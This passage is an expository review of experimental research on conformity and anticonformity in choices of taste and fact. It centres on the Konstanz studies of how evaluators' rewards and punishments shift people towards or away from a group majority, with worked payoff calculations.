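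This is hard to explain as people using others' orders to work out what they would like, since that should have made them more satisfied. People might instead order different things so that the group can learn about more of them. Ariely and Levav tested this with wine, using 45 groups of business students. Some groups had already tasted the four wines they were choosing from, so they had less to learn. Their choices were slightly less varied than the other groups' (0.65 against 0.73), but the difference could have been due to chance. Even these groups chose more variety than random groupings of the same orders would have shown (0.54).

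The students also completed a questionnaire measuring their need for uniqueness, or how much they wanted to be different from other people. Groups with a higher average need chose more varied wines. This correlation fits the idea that people order something different to present themselves as individuals, but it can't establish it.

A person who orders the pale ale because a friend has just ordered the lager anticonforms to the friend's choice, but she may be conforming to a custom. Ariely and Levav suggest that ordering different dishes may itself be a social norm, and point out that diners rarely choose something much more expensive than what everyone else orders, or a small salad when the others order main courses. At a table of two or three, there is also often no majority to avoid, because the second person to order has heard only one choice.

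### Wanting to be different

To show that a wish to be different affects choices, an experimenter has to change the wish. Griskevicius, Goldstein and colleagues (2006) tried to do this in *Going Along Versus Going Alone* by priming, which means activating a motive and then measuring its effect on an apparently unrelated choice. Participants read a story of about 850 words and imagined themselves in it. In one story, they were alone in a house at night as an intruder approached the bedroom. In another, they spent a romantic day with someone very attractive. A control group read about lost concert tickets or read nothing.

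In the first experiment, 237 students privately rated how interesting they found 40 pictures. They later rated one of the pictures again, after seeing ratings from three supposed members of their group. Students who had read about the intruder moved closer to the group's rating than control students did, whether the group liked the picture or not. The romantic story made men conform less, but only when the group disliked the picture. Women who had read it conformed slightly more when the group liked the picture, though this could have been chance.

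Griskevicius and colleagues explain the men's response as showing off. A man who praises a picture that everyone else dislikes seems both independent and positive, while one who dislikes what everyone else enjoys may just seem disagreeable. If so, men should be more careful about going against the group on questions of fact, where they could be proved wrong.

A second experiment tested this with 69 students, who answered three questions of taste, such as whether they preferred a Mercedes or a BMW, and three of fact, such as whether New York or San Francisco was more expensive. Beside each question they saw that between 72 and 89 per cent of earlier students had chosen the same answer. After the romantic story, men followed the majority less than the control group did on questions of taste, and women followed it more. On questions of fact, both men and women tended to follow it more after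 the story. The answers were supposedly private, so if the men were showing off, they had no apparent audience.

This is one of the few experiments in which the same people answered both kinds of question, but it is weak evidence. The experiment split its 69 students by sex and by story, so the groups averaged fewer than 20 people. The result for men's tastes agreed with the first experiment, but psychologists have failed to replicate many other priming effects, including effects of romantic primes on men's spending and risk-taking. The men who conformed less than the control group may also only have become more independent.

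Imhoff and Erb (2009), in *What motivates nonconformity?*, manipulated the wish to be different more directly. They gave people a personality test and then invented the results. According to *Embrace Your Inner Eccentric*, a Scientific American article that Erb co-wrote, they told half the participants that they had very pronounced traits, and the other half that their personalities were simply normal. Everyone then saw a chart showing either 79 or 21 per cent of people in favour of German trains dropping their dining cars, and gave their own opinion.

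Because the same opinion was sometimes popular and sometimes not, the experimenters could separate people's views on dining cars from their response to the majority. People who had learned that they were normal leaned towards the minority opinion, while those who had learned that they were unusual tended to agree with the majority. In another experiment, Imhoff and Erb gave participants a different way to feel unique again, and the resistance to the majority disappeared. This is good evidence that participants had resisted because they wanted to feel different, not because the feedback had made them trust the majority less. Whether trains need dining cars is a question of policy as well as taste, so the result shows that the wish to be different isn't confined to things like pictures and beer.

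People can also satisfy the wish to be different without rejecting the majority altogether. Scientific American describes experiments in which Cindy Chan and her colleagues asked people to choose among products after seeing what a group they belonged to preferred. They tended to choose the group's brand, but those with a high need for uniqueness picked a different model or colour of that brand. In an experiment that offers only two paintings, such a person would have to choose between fitting in and standing out.

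The wish to be different also varies between cultures. In a 1999 experiment by Heejung Kim and Hazel Rose Markus, people at San Francisco airport chose one of five pens, of which one or two were a different colour from the rest. Americans took a pen of the rarer colour about three times in four, and East Asians about one time in four. Someone choosing at random would get the rarer colour between 20 and 40 per cent of the time, so the Americans' choices were far from chance, but the East Asians may have had little or no preference for the common colour and were not necessarily conforming.

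### Telling the two explanations apart

In matters of taste, people respond to a majority in varied ways. This may be because the majority is weak evidence about what they will like, so their response depends on how well they know their own taste and how typical they think it is. Or it may be because some people use their choices to express who they are, so their response depends on how much they want to stand out, and from whom.

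Evidence that some people anticonform doesn't settle which of these explanations is right. Suppose you have learned that you share the popular taste only 30 per cent of the time. If four strangers in five prefer the van Gogh, the chance that you will is about 0.39, by the same calculation as before. If you can't see either painting, the Renoir is the better choice, even if you have no wish to be different. The crowd was a similarly bad guide for people with unusual taste in jokes.

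A better test is to vary how similar the other people are. If you treat their choices as evidence, you should follow them more when they share your taste, but if you want to be different, you may most want to distinguish yourself from people like you. Griskevicius and colleagues cite work from the 1970s in which meeting someone very similar made people less willing to conform.

Experimenters can also let people try all the options first. People who already know which wine they like can learn little from what others order, so they should largely stop using those orders as evidence, but any wish to be different should remain. The business students who had tasted their wines still chose more variety than chance would produce, which favours a wish to be different as the explanation. However, they had drunk only an ounce of each wine and may not have decided which they liked.

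How much people enjoy what they chose is also informative. People who use the majority's choices well should end up with things they like more, just as the players collecting salt ended up with more of it. Avoiding a popular choice to be different may mean giving up something they would have preferred, as many of the beer drinkers seem to have done, though they may not regret it if being different matters more to them.

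## Being picked for reward or punishment, 2016 to 2025

Someone who doesn't care about being different may still avoid a popular painting because she wants a prize that only one person in the group will get, and thinks she has a better chance if she isn't competing with people who chose the same thing. Dvorak and colleagues analysed a game that shows when this makes sense and when it is better to blend in.

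### Three players and an evaluator

Two players choose at the same time between the van Gogh and the Renoir. You are the third player, and you choose after seeing both their choices. An evaluator looks at the three choices, without knowing who went last, and picks one player, who gains or loses an amount of money *m*.

You would also like to have the painting you prefer. Let *t* be how much you would pay to get it instead of the other one. As in the earlier examples, one painting is generally liked, and each person, including the evaluator, prefers it with probability *p* > 1/2. You don't know which painting it is or which one the evaluator likes.

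If the first two players choose different paintings, you can't be the odd one out, and you do best to take the one you like. The choice is harder when they both choose the same one. You could conform by joining them even though you prefer the other painting, or anticonform by taking the other even though you prefer theirs.

### An evaluator who picks whoever stands out

Under the salience rule, the evaluator picks the odd one out if there is one, and otherwise picks at random. Suppose that *m* is 10 euros, as it was when Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz ran the game with students in Konstanz, and that the evaluator is choosing someone to lose it. You like the Renoir, but the other two took the van Gogh. You will lose the money if you take the Renoir, but have a one in three chance of losing it if you join them. Joining them therefore saves you two thirds of 10 euros on average, or 6.67 euros,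 and is the better choice unless having the Renoir is worth more to you than that.

Now suppose that there are 10 euros to win and that you and the other two all like the van Gogh. If you take it, you have one chance in three of winning. If you take the Renoir, you stand out and win for certain. The condition for going against your own taste is the same in both cases:

t/m < 2/3

With a reward at stake, the first two players may also want to stand out. If tastes are very similar, a player who likes the van Gogh expects the other to take it, and can improve her chances by taking the Renoir. This adds at most 40 cents to her expected winnings when *p* is 0.6, but up to 6.40 euros when it is 0.9. The first two players' choices may therefore not reveal their tastes. Under threat of punishment, however, they want to match each other, and the best way to do that without communicating is for each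 to follow her own taste.

### An evaluator who picks by taste

Under the homophily rule, the evaluator rewards a player who chose as she would have and punishes one who didn't. If several players qualify, or if all three chose alike, she picks among them at random. Dvorak and colleagues show that the first two players then do best by following their own tastes, so their choices are evidence about what the evaluator likes.

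Suppose again that you like the Renoir and the other two took the van Gogh. There are two ways this could have happened. You may have the unusual taste and they the popular one, which has a chance of (1 − p)p². Or you may have the popular taste and they the unusual one, which has a chance of p(1 − p)². Together these come to p(1 − p). The evaluator shares your taste with a chance of 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. Averaging over the two cases,

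chance that the evaluator sides with you = 2p²(1 − p)² / p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.6 this is 0.48. If the evaluator is looking for someone to punish and you keep the Renoir, she picks you unless she likes it too, which means a chance of 0.52. If you join the others, the chance is one in three. In general, you should conform under the threat of punishment if

t/m < 2/3 − 2p(1 − p)

For 10 euros and *p* = 0.6, the limit is 1.87 euros.

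If she has a reward to give, keeping the Renoir wins it with a chance of 0.48, which is better than one in three, so you have no reason to join the others. Conforming for a reward makes sense only if

t/m < 1/3 − 2p(1 − p)

The right-hand side is positive only when *p* is above about 0.79.

The remaining case is a reward when all three of you like the van Gogh. Either all three have the popular taste, with a chance of p³, or all three have the unusual one, with a chance of (1 − p)³. The chance that the evaluator likes the van Gogh as well is therefore

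(p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴) / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

With *p* = 0.6 this is 0.55, so she prefers the Renoir with a chance of 0.45. You would win one time in three with the van Gogh, but 45 per cent of the time with the Renoir. You should anticonform if

t/m < 2/3 − (p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴) / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

For 10 euros the limit is 1.12 euros. It falls to zero when *p* reaches about 0.70.

The table shows the limits when 10 euros are at stake. Going against your own taste is worthwhile if following it is worth less to you than the amount shown.

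| Evaluator's rule | Conform under punishment | Conform under reward | Anticonform under reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience, any *p* | €6.67 | never | €6.67 |
| Homophily, *p* = 0.6 | €1.87 | never | €1.12 |
| Homophily, *p* = 0.75 | €2.92 | never | never |
| Homophily, *p* = 0.9 | €4.87 | €1.53 | never |

Under the homophily rule with *p* = 0.75, you have no reason to change your choice to get a reward. If you like the Renoir and the others took the van Gogh, you win 37.5 per cent of the time by keeping the Renoir, which is better than one in three. If you also like the van Gogh, you win only 27 per cent of the time by switching away from it.

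Punishment always favours conformity, because the evaluator is more likely to share the majority's taste than yours and because joining the majority lets you share the risk of punishment with two other people. With a reward, these considerations conflict, since the majority's painting is more likely to please the evaluator but you have to share your chance of winning. When tastes are almost unrelated (*p* close to 0.5), you can learn hardly anything about the evaluator from the majority's choice, so only the sharing matters. Conforming to avoid a punishment and anticonforming to win a reward are then each worth about 1.67 euros.

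Animals face similar incentives. Nöbel and colleagues compare two kinds of choice. An animal choosing between two limited sources of food gets more at the less popular one, while an animal choosing between two paths past a predator that prefers to attack small groups is safer on the busier one. Forecasters who compete for a prize also have a reason to make different forecasts. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025) note in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* that an expert whose forecast differs from the others' will share the prize with fewer rivals if the forecast is right.

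### Larger groups and smaller stakes

At the start you leaned towards the Renoir, while four of five strangers had chosen the van Gogh. If the strangers followed their own tastes and *p* is 0.6, the probability that the evaluator prefers the van Gogh is 0.54.

If she is going to punish someone and you keep the Renoir, she picks you 27 per cent of the time, because you share the risk with the one stranger who also chose it. Switching lowers your risk to 9 per cent, which is worth 1.77 euros. If she has a reward to give, switching lowers your chance of getting it from 23 to 11 per cent, which costs you 1.23 euros.

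A larger group makes standing out more attractive. If you and all five strangers like the van Gogh, taking the Renoir raises your chance of a reward from 17 to 42 per cent, a gain of 2.49 euros, compared with 1.12 euros in the group of three. But if one stranger has already taken the Renoir, the gain drops to 1.03 euros because you would share the advantage.

In the experiment, participants who followed their own taste got an art postcard of a painting they had chosen. Few people would pay even a euro to get one postcard instead of another. Only one set of choices in each domain counted for the 10 euros, but participants also took home only one of their chosen paintings, so the odds reduced both incentives. The exact limits therefore matter less than whether *p* allows any conformity or anticonformity at all. Because the money was worth so much more than the choice of postcard, a player who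 thought only about money and postcards would nearly always conform under the threat of punishment. If she could win a reward instead, her choice would depend on how alike she thought people's tastes were.

Real players would find this hard to work out in a laboratory, and they don't know *p*. Dvorak and colleagues present the model as an illustration of the incentives. It also simplifies the evaluator, who follows one rule exactly and has no aims of her own.

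### An evaluator who rewards the right answer

On a question of fact, the evaluator might want to reward someone who is right or punish someone who is wrong. Dvorak and colleagues analyse this performance rule in an appendix. They treat the generally preferred option as the correct answer, so *p* is the chance that a person gets it right.

The evaluator has to count opinions, as you did with the airports. If all three players say what they think, a lone answer can do no better than a tie. Suppose two players say Madrid and one says Miami. If the evaluator also thinks it is Madrid, there are three opinions against one, and she should treat Miami as wrong. If she thinks it is Miami, there are two on each side, and she has no reason to favour either answer.

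Under the threat of punishment, the danger of standing out depends on how she breaks the tie. If she always goes with her own opinion, she behaves as she would under the homophily rule, and joining the majority is worth 1.87 euros when *p* is 0.6. If she always goes with the majority, she punishes the odd one out every time, and joining is worth 6.67 euros, as under the salience rule. So an evaluator who cares about accuracy gives you at least as much reason to conform as one who goes by taste. (The appendix prints the condition for conforming the wrong way round in its propositions, but the proofs make the direction clear.)

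When players compete for a reward, the performance rule gives them no reason to anticonform. Suppose the evaluator broke ties in favour of her own opinion, and third players exploited this by contradicting the first two whenever they privately agreed with them. Lone answers would then often be insincere, so with *p* = 0.6 the majority in a divided group would be right 65 per cent of the time instead of 60. If the majority said Madrid, even an evaluator who had initially thought the answer was Miami would give Madrid a 55 per cent chance and reward someone who had said it. Players would therefore gain nothing by standing out.

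The homophily rule and the performance rule thus lead to different predictions about rewards for answering hard questions. The Konstanz questions were so hard that a typical student could do little better than guess, which puts *p* close to 0.5. To stand out, some players should give an answer they don't believe if they expect an evaluator to reward whoever agrees with her, but none should if they expect her to weigh all the answers as evidence.

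### Whom the evaluators picked

Of the 396 students in the first Konstanz experiment, 294 were both players and evaluators, and the other 102 were in control sessions without rewards or punishments. Each evaluator saw the choices of another group and picked one of its three members, 30 times for facts and 30 times for paintings. The evaluators had already chosen between the same answers and paintings, so the experimenters knew which option each of them preferred.

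In the basic version (S0), evaluators earned nothing for their decisions. They gave about 80 per cent of rewards to people who had made the same choice as them, for facts and paintings alike. It would have been about half if they had picked at random. When they had to punish someone, they tended to spare those who had agreed with them.

The experimenters were surprised by how little it mattered whether a choice stood out, so they tried to make it matter more, in two steps:

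- **S1.** Several evaluators judged the same group, and each earned up to 20 cents per decision, depending on how many others had picked the same person. The three choices appeared in random order, so two people who had made the same choice were impossible to tell apart. Picking the odd one out was the only sure way to match other evaluators.
- **S2.** Evaluators had the same incentive, but they and everyone else had also practised before the experiment began. They saw sets of three icons, such as two with one dot and one with three dots, and earned money for picking the same icon as other people.

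Dvorak and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates separately how much evaluators favoured their own choice and how much they favoured the odd one out. The table shows the model's estimates of the percentage of evaluators who would pick the lone chooser in a group where two people chose one option and the third chose the other.

| Situation | S0 | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward, facts** | | | |
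| Evaluator agrees with the lone chooser | 74 | 75 | 84 |
| Evaluator agrees with the majority | 12 | 15 | 54 |
| **Reward, paintings** | | | |
| Evaluator agrees with the lone chooser | 79 | 77 | 88 |
| Evaluator agrees with the majority | 25 | 26 | 70 |
| **Punishment, facts** | | | |
| Evaluator agrees with the lone chooser | 31 | 62 | 84 |
| Evaluator agrees with the majority | 79 | 80 | 90 |
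| **Punishment, paintings** | | | |
| Evaluator agrees with the lone chooser | 25 | 55 | 89 |
| Evaluator agrees with the majority | 80 | 79 | 93 |

In S0, evaluators mostly followed their own preferences. For paintings, they rewarded a choice they agreed with about as often when one person made it as when two did. S1 hardly changed how evaluators gave rewards, even though they could have earned slightly more by always picking the lone chooser. But it led them to punish lone choosers more often, including those they agreed with.

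Perhaps people are willing to single out a stranger for punishment but want a reward to go to someone who chose as they did. On factual questions, another possible explanation is that evaluators are trying to guess whom others will pick. They can expect others to punish the person who gave the lone answer, because that answer stands out and is probably wrong. When they are guessing whom others will reward, the lone answer still stands out, but the fact that it is probably wrong counts against picking that person.

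For punishments, S1 was enough to make standing out matter more than the evaluator's own preference, but for rewards this happened only after the practice with icons. This shows that people can use the salience rule, but not that they often do, since few managers earn a bonus for promoting the same person as other managers would. The S2 sessions also took place in 2023, about five years after the others, so the training was not the only difference between them.

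### Why standing out still gets people picked

Even in S0, evaluators picked the lone chooser more than a third of the time. For paintings, they did so slightly more than half the time, for both rewards and punishments. The homophily rule would produce nearly the same result, so this is weak evidence that evaluators notice whoever stands out.

An evaluator who goes by taste is really choosing between two paintings, not three people. With *p* = 0.6, she prefers the lone chooser's painting 48 per cent of the time, and whenever she does, there is only one person she can reward. The other two share the remaining 52 per cent, or 26 per cent each. The lone chooser's chance would fall below a third only if *p* were above 0.79. (Taste alone can't push it above a half, so the slight excess for paintings may reflect a little salience or just chance.)

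When evaluators chose whom to reward, they picked lone choosers about ten percentage points less often on facts than on paintings. The paper's text gives this lower figure for punishment, but its estimates and its comparison of the two treatments show it for reward. The difference fits the performance rule, since a lone answer to a factual question is less likely to be correct, while a lone choice of painting can't be wrong.

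But evaluators did not weigh the answers as neutrally as the performance rule requires. An evaluator who agrees with the lone answer should be indifferent, because there are then two opinions on each side. In the model, she rewards the lone answer 74 per cent of the time. She may put more weight on her own judgement than on a stranger's, as people did in most of the experiments on social learning, or she may like to reward people who agree with her. These two explanations are hard to tell apart on a factual question, because anyone who believes an answer also believes the people who gave it are right.

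"Homophily" also suggests a liking for similar people, which the experiment can't show. The evaluators saw only answers and paintings, and someone who rewards the Renoir may just be voting for the picture they think is better. This distinction doesn't change the players' incentives, but it matters when we apply the result to promotions, where managers see the people and may favour those who resemble them in other ways. Dvorak and colleagues cite a study in which managers favoured people similar to themselves when choosing which employees to promote as "talents".

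The results for colours are less one-sided. In a second experiment, with 475 other students, evaluators picked one of four colours designed by members of a group, and the colour's designer gained or lost 2 euros. Evaluators giving a reward tended to choose colours they found beautiful. They picked the colour furthest from the others only slightly more often than chance (25%).

However, distance is a crude measure of how much a colour stands out, since a bright red may stand out more than a brown that is mathematically further from the rest. After the experiment, participants tried to agree on which of the four colours stood out. In the version with a reward and no payment for matching other evaluators, the colour they named had about three times the odds of winning of an equally beautiful and interesting colour. The estimated difference between a colour that an evaluator found very beautiful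 and one she didn't find beautiful at all was about as large. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that similarity matters much more than salience for evaluators' decisions. This conclusion is well supported for facts and paintings but less clear for colours.

### What to wear to a job interview

In a light-hearted talk to graduate students, the economist Ariel Rubinstein recommended wearing jeans and a T-shirt to job interviews. Rubinstein (2013), in *10 Q&A*, argued that a department that turns down a good student for looking sloppy doesn't deserve her, and that a mediocre student has no other way to get noticed. The second argument relies on the salience rule. Dvorak and colleagues think the advice may be sound because the interviewer might be someone like Rubinstein.

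Suppose you and nine equally good candidates apply for a job. The other nine wear suits, and one interviewer in five prefers casual clothes. If you wear a suit too, you have a 10 per cent chance whoever interviews you. Wearing jeans lowers that chance to zero with a conventional interviewer but raises it to 100 per cent with one who prefers casual clothes, so your overall chance is 20 per cent.

The advantage disappears if others follow the same advice. If two of the ten candidates wear jeans, each has a 10 per cent chance, the same as the candidates in suits. If a third candidate wears jeans, jeans become the worse choice. Under the homophily rule, a reward therefore encourages candidates to divide in roughly the same proportions as interviewers' tastes. The outcome is harder to predict under the salience rule, because an outfit stands out only while few people wear it, whatever interviewers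 like.

The Santa Fe Institute, where Katrin Schmelz was a fellow, points out in its summary of the study that standing out fails when a population is too homogeneous. If only one interviewer in twenty likes casual clothes, jeans give you a 5 per cent chance and a suit 10 per cent. The threshold depends on the number of candidates, though. With fifty candidates, the suit would give you only 2 per cent, and jeans would again be the better choice. Standing out works only if few candidates dress differently and enough interviewers like it.

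A committee makes standing out riskier than a single interviewer does. If five people decide by majority vote, and each has a one-in-five chance of preferring casual clothes, a majority will prefer them only 6 per cent of the time. With ten candidates, the suit is now the better choice, even though interviewers' tastes are as varied as before.

The Santa Fe Institute warns that homogeneous organisations that want a more diverse staff may undermine their own efforts, since few of their evaluators will prefer a candidate who is different. Candidates can foresee this, so those who could hide what makes them different have a reason to do so. The employer may then conclude that nobody unusual applied.

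All of this assumes you don't know who will interview you. If you know the interviewer's taste, your best choice is to match it, whatever the other candidates are wearing. Dvorak and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people move towards an evaluator's preferences when they know them. The other candidates' choices matter because they are evidence about the interviewer's taste and determine how many people you will have to share your chances with.

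## Choices among facts, paintings and colours, 2017 to 2025

Given how the evaluators in Konstanz picked people, a player who cared only about money should have agreed with the group to avoid a punishment and differed from it to win a reward. Players did shift in these directions. But they already tended to follow the group, more so for facts than for paintings, and a reward usually weakened this tendency without reversing it.

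Dvorak and colleagues ran two experiments with 871 students in all. In the first, students answered factual questions and chose paintings in groups of three. In the second, they mixed colours or judged them.

### Predicting what someone would choose alone

Asking someone to choose twice, once before she sees what a group chose and once after, can give a misleading measure of the group's influence. She may stick to her first choice just to appear consistent, or change it because she thinks being asked again means she is supposed to. These effects push in opposite directions, so it is hard to tell whether the result overstates or understates the group's influence.

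No participant in the first Konstanz experiment answered the same question twice. Suppose there are three paintings of flowers, by van Gogh, Monet and Renoir. On your own, you choose the Monet over the van Gogh, and later the Renoir over the Monet. You should then also prefer the Renoir to the van Gogh. Economists call this property of preferences transitivity.

You then choose between the Renoir and the van Gogh, after seeing which one the other two members of your group chose. They chose alone, because each member started with a different two of the three pairs. If both chose the van Gogh and you choose it too, you have probably conformed.

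Two choices don't always determine the third. If you prefer both the Renoir and the van Gogh to the Monet, you could prefer either of them to the other. Students therefore also marked on a sliding scale how strong each preference was. If you preferred the Renoir to the Monet by 60 points and the van Gogh to the Monet by 20, the prediction is that you will prefer the Renoir to the van Gogh by half the difference, or 20 points.

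Each student made 20 choices alone and then 10 with information about the others, first in one domain and then in the other. To stay consistent with her earlier choices on purpose, a student would have had to remember the right two of the 20 and work out what they implied. If any students did this, the measured effects understate the group's influence.

Unlike Asch's and Crutchfield's methods, this one works without deception, because the students saw real choices by real people.

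### Allowing for inconsistency

People's preferences aren't perfectly transitive, so some predictions fail even without social influence. To measure how often, Dvorak and colleagues looked at cases in which the other two group members had chosen different paintings. Either choice then put the student in a majority of two, so the group gave the student little reason to switch. In these cases students departed from the predicted choice about 27 per cent of the time, and between 20 and 34 per cent in every treatment.

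Suppose that students depart from the prediction 60 per cent of the time when both others chose the other option, and 15 per cent of the time when both others chose the predicted one. In the second case, we would have expected 27 per cent to depart through inconsistency alone. The lower figure is a sign of conformity, because the others' agreement kept some students with the predicted option. Although the 15 per cent left an option that both others had taken, only a figure above 27 per cent would be evidence of anticonformity.

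The baseline also helps check whether students were honest when they chose alone. Someone who hopes for a reward and expects evaluators to pick whoever stands out may go against her own taste from the start. She would then return to the painting she really prefers when the others are split, and the predictions would fail more often under reward than in other treatments. They didn't, so probably few students did this.

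### What 10 euros did

The main treatments were reward and punishment, with 54 students in each, and the evaluators in them were not paid for agreeing with each other. Another 60 students were in a control, where they saw one another's choices but had no evaluator.

Dvorak and colleagues estimated how likely students were to leave their predicted choice, controlling for how strongly they preferred it. The table shows each coefficient and, as a percentage, the corresponding chance that a student with no predicted preference for either option leaves the predicted one. A coefficient of zero means a 50% chance of leaving, a negative coefficient means a lower chance, and a positive coefficient means a higher one.

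| What both others chose | Reward | Control | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | | | |
| The predicted option | −1.41 (20%) | −2.41 (8%) | −2.77 (6%) |
| The other option | 0.56 (64%) | 1.54 (82%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| **Paintings** | | | |
| The predicted option | −0.24 (44%) | −1.22 (23%) | −2.18 (10%) |
| The other option | 0.06 (51%) | 0.87 (70%) | 1.17 (76%) |

Without any influence from the group, all these percentages would be 50. (They are not comparable with the baseline of 27 per cent, which includes students with strong preferences, who seldom change their minds.)

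In the control condition, students followed the group in both domains, but more so on facts. When both others had made the same choice as a student with no preference, the student abandoned it only 8 per cent of the time for facts, compared with 23 per cent for paintings. The threat of punishment made students less likely to abandon a choice that others shared and more likely to abandon one that nobody shared. The prospect of a reward had the opposite effect. For paintings, it almost eliminated the group's influence, since students with no preference abandoned their choice about half the time whatever the others had chosen.

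Monetary incentives moved students about equally far in both domains, which differed mainly in where the students started. In the first row of each half, the difference between reward and punishment is larger for paintings (1.94) than for facts (1.36), but in the second row it is larger for facts (1.76) than for paintings (1.11). The two differences add up to 3.05 for paintings and 3.12 for facts.

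The estimates are rough. All four differences between reward and punishment are more than twice their standard errors, but the difference between control and punishment in the first row (−2.41 and −2.77) could easily be due to chance.

In every row, reward changed choices from the control at least as much as punishment did, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically reliable. You might expect punishment to have had the larger effect, because people usually mind losing 10 euros more than they enjoy winning 10. One reason it didn't may be that many students in the control were already following the group, so the threat of punishment could change few of their choices.

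Students competing for a reward could have earned more by standing out. Evaluators in this treatment rewarded a student who was alone in choosing a painting slightly more than half the time, while a student who chose the same painting as the other two had a one-in-three chance of the reward. Standing out therefore earned almost 2 euros more on average if that choice was the one that counted. Yet students with no preference took the majority's painting at least half the time. They had little opportunity to discover their mistake, because they learned whom the evaluators had picked only after finishing all the choices in a domain.

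### Anticonformists under reward

As with the political questions in Bern, average conformity can hide some anticonformists, so Dvorak and colleagues also looked for distinct types of student. They described each type by how often its members moved towards and away from the majority, and added another type only if it improved the fit to the data enough to justify the extra complexity. They found one type that conformed and another that anticonformed in all six combinations of reward treatment and domain. Anticonformists made up between 15 and 51 per cent of the students, and appeared for facts as well as paintings.

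Anticonformity on facts makes sense if these students expected evaluators to follow the homophily rule, because under that rule standing out is the better way to win a reward when the questions are very hard.

Under punishment, the method found no anticonformists. For facts, a single conformist type was enough to describe the students' choices. For paintings, two of the three treatments had both a strongly conformist type, which included 57 to 85 per cent of the students, and a less conformist type.

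These types describe patterns in a treatment better than they describe individuals, because each student made only ten informed choices in a domain and the analysis used only those on which the other two group members had agreed. The number of types also depends on the statistical method. In their 2020 version, Dvorak and colleagues combined some treatments and chose the number of types by testing how well each model predicted data it had not been fitted to. They again found anticonformists under reward in both domains, but for facts under punishment they found two types, one moderately conformist and one extremely conformist.

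The 2020 version also relates the types to students' scores on a questionnaire about conformity. In the reward treatments for paintings, a student who scored one standard deviation above the average had an estimated 85 per cent chance of being a conformist, compared with 49 per cent for a student one standard deviation below it. This suggests that the reward brought out existing differences between people. But the students filled in the questionnaire after making their choices, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

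Anticonformists were found in every reward treatment, but conformists outnumbered them in most of the treatments. This is consistent with the conclusion of Dvorak and colleagues in the published article that anticonformity emerges "only under specific circumstances", because that conclusion is about averages. It is more cautious than the conclusion of the 2020 version, that rewards increased anticonformity in all of its tasks. Students left the majority more often under reward than under punishment, but the average student left a shared choice more often than the baseline in only one treatment of the first experiment.

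That treatment combined paintings, a reward, and the training in which everyone practised picking the odd one out of three icons. The coefficients changed sign in this treatment, to 0.43 when both others had chosen the predicted painting and −0.70 when both had chosen the other one. A student with no preference would leave a painting 61 per cent of the time if both others had chosen it, but only 33 per cent of the time if neither had. Both coefficients are less than two standard errors from zero, so even this result is not very secure.

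For facts, the same training and reward brought the coefficients close to zero (−0.13 and 0.14), so the majority had almost no effect on students' choices on average. Conformists and anticonformists probably cancelled each other out. The training alone can't have produced these changes, because a control group that had the same training but no evaluator still conformed. Expecting a reward for standing out offset students' usual conformity on facts and more than offset their weaker conformity on paintings.

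### Mixing colours

Dvorak and colleagues designed the second experiment to make anticonformity more likely. They expected students to care more about being different when they had made something themselves than when they chose between two options.

Each group had four designers. They started with eight colours, including black and white, and made new ones by mixing two at a time. In each of eight rounds, designers had two minutes to mix colours and could put up to four on a shortlist. Each designer submitted one colour from her shortlist, saw what the other three had submitted, and could then switch to another colour on her list. An evaluator saw the original choices of three designers and the revised choice of the fourth, and picked one colour. The designer who had submitted it gained or lost 2 euros.

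To measure conformity, Dvorak and colleagues treated each colour as a point in a three-dimensional space with axes for red, green and blue. They ranked the four colours on a designer's shortlist by their distance from the nearest of the other designers' colours, from 1 (most similar) to 4 (most different). Random choices would have an average rank of 2.5. The designers' choices averaged 2.74 under reward and 2.41 under punishment.

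The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Under reward, designers chose colours that were on average about 12 per cent further from their nearest neighbour than under punishment. When the experimenters also paid evaluators for picking the same colour as each other, the average ranks were 2.61 and 2.43. In that version, reward and punishment differed clearly in distance to the nearest colour, but not in distance to all three colours or to their average.

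Designers who could win a reward were more likely to replace a colour if it resembled someone else's, at least when evaluators weren't paid for matching. When designers could be punished instead, neither similarity nor how beautiful or interesting they found the colour made a difference to whether they replaced it. So there is clearer evidence that designers tried to stand out for rewards than that they tried to blend in to avoid punishment.

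Conforming was also harder than in the first experiment, where a participant could choose the van Gogh even if the other two members of the group had taken it. A designer could choose only among her own four colours, and may not have had one close to what the others had made. A lack of opportunity may therefore explain some of the low conformity with colours.

The experiment had no control group, because Dvorak and colleagues couldn't think of a suitable one, so we don't know whether the reward pushed designers apart or the punishment drew them together. Chance would produce an average of 2.5, but designers might not choose at random even without an evaluator. Designers could also have learned what their evaluator liked and responded to that instead of to each other, because each group kept the same evaluator for all eight rounds and saw which colour won or lost each time.

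A designer's first choice also doesn't show what she would have chosen without a reward or punishment, because she knew it would probably go to the evaluator. A designer who hoped for a reward might choose an unusual colour from the start and have no reason to change it later, so she would look independent.

Dvorak and colleagues report that conformity was strongest for facts, weaker for paintings and weakest for colours. The colour choices involved different students, larger groups, smaller payments, repeated feedback and a different measure of conformity, so the comparison is weak evidence that creative work makes people less conformist.

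### Is it because facts have correct answers?

The comparison between facts and paintings is much better, because the same students made both kinds of choice, with the same payments and group sizes, and the order of the two domains varied between sessions. Students followed the group more on facts than on paintings even in the control condition, so the difference can't be due to what they expected from an evaluator.

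Dvorak and colleagues had predicted this because only the factual questions have correct answers. But the two tasks also differed in how well students could judge the options, what they lost by changing their choice, and how much they expressed about themselves by choosing. Any of these differences might have produced the same result.

#### Difficulty

The questions were so hard that it is not obvious why the majority should have been useful. If each student is right only 52 per cent of the time, an answer that two others agree on has a 54 per cent chance of being correct, so a student who realised how little the others knew would have learned almost nothing from them.

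This doesn't rule out informational influence, since even a weak hint is worth following when you have no other information. Students may also have overestimated what the others knew. Some questions were easier than the airport question about Madrid and Miami. The full list includes whether Atlanta's airport or London Heathrow had more passengers (96 million against 73 million), and whether Madonna or the Beatles had sold more records in Germany (12.3 million against 7.6 million).

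Another possibility is that people follow others when they are unsure, whether or not there is a correct answer. The students in Konstanz could tell by looking which of two paintings they liked, but not how many passengers had used an airport. In Bern, Franzen and Mader found at least as much conformity on unfamiliar political questions as on easy judgements of lines. In both experiments, people conformed at least as much on the questions they were probably less sure about, which were factual in Konstanz and matters of opinion in Bern. This suggests that uncertainty may matter more than whether a question has a correct answer.

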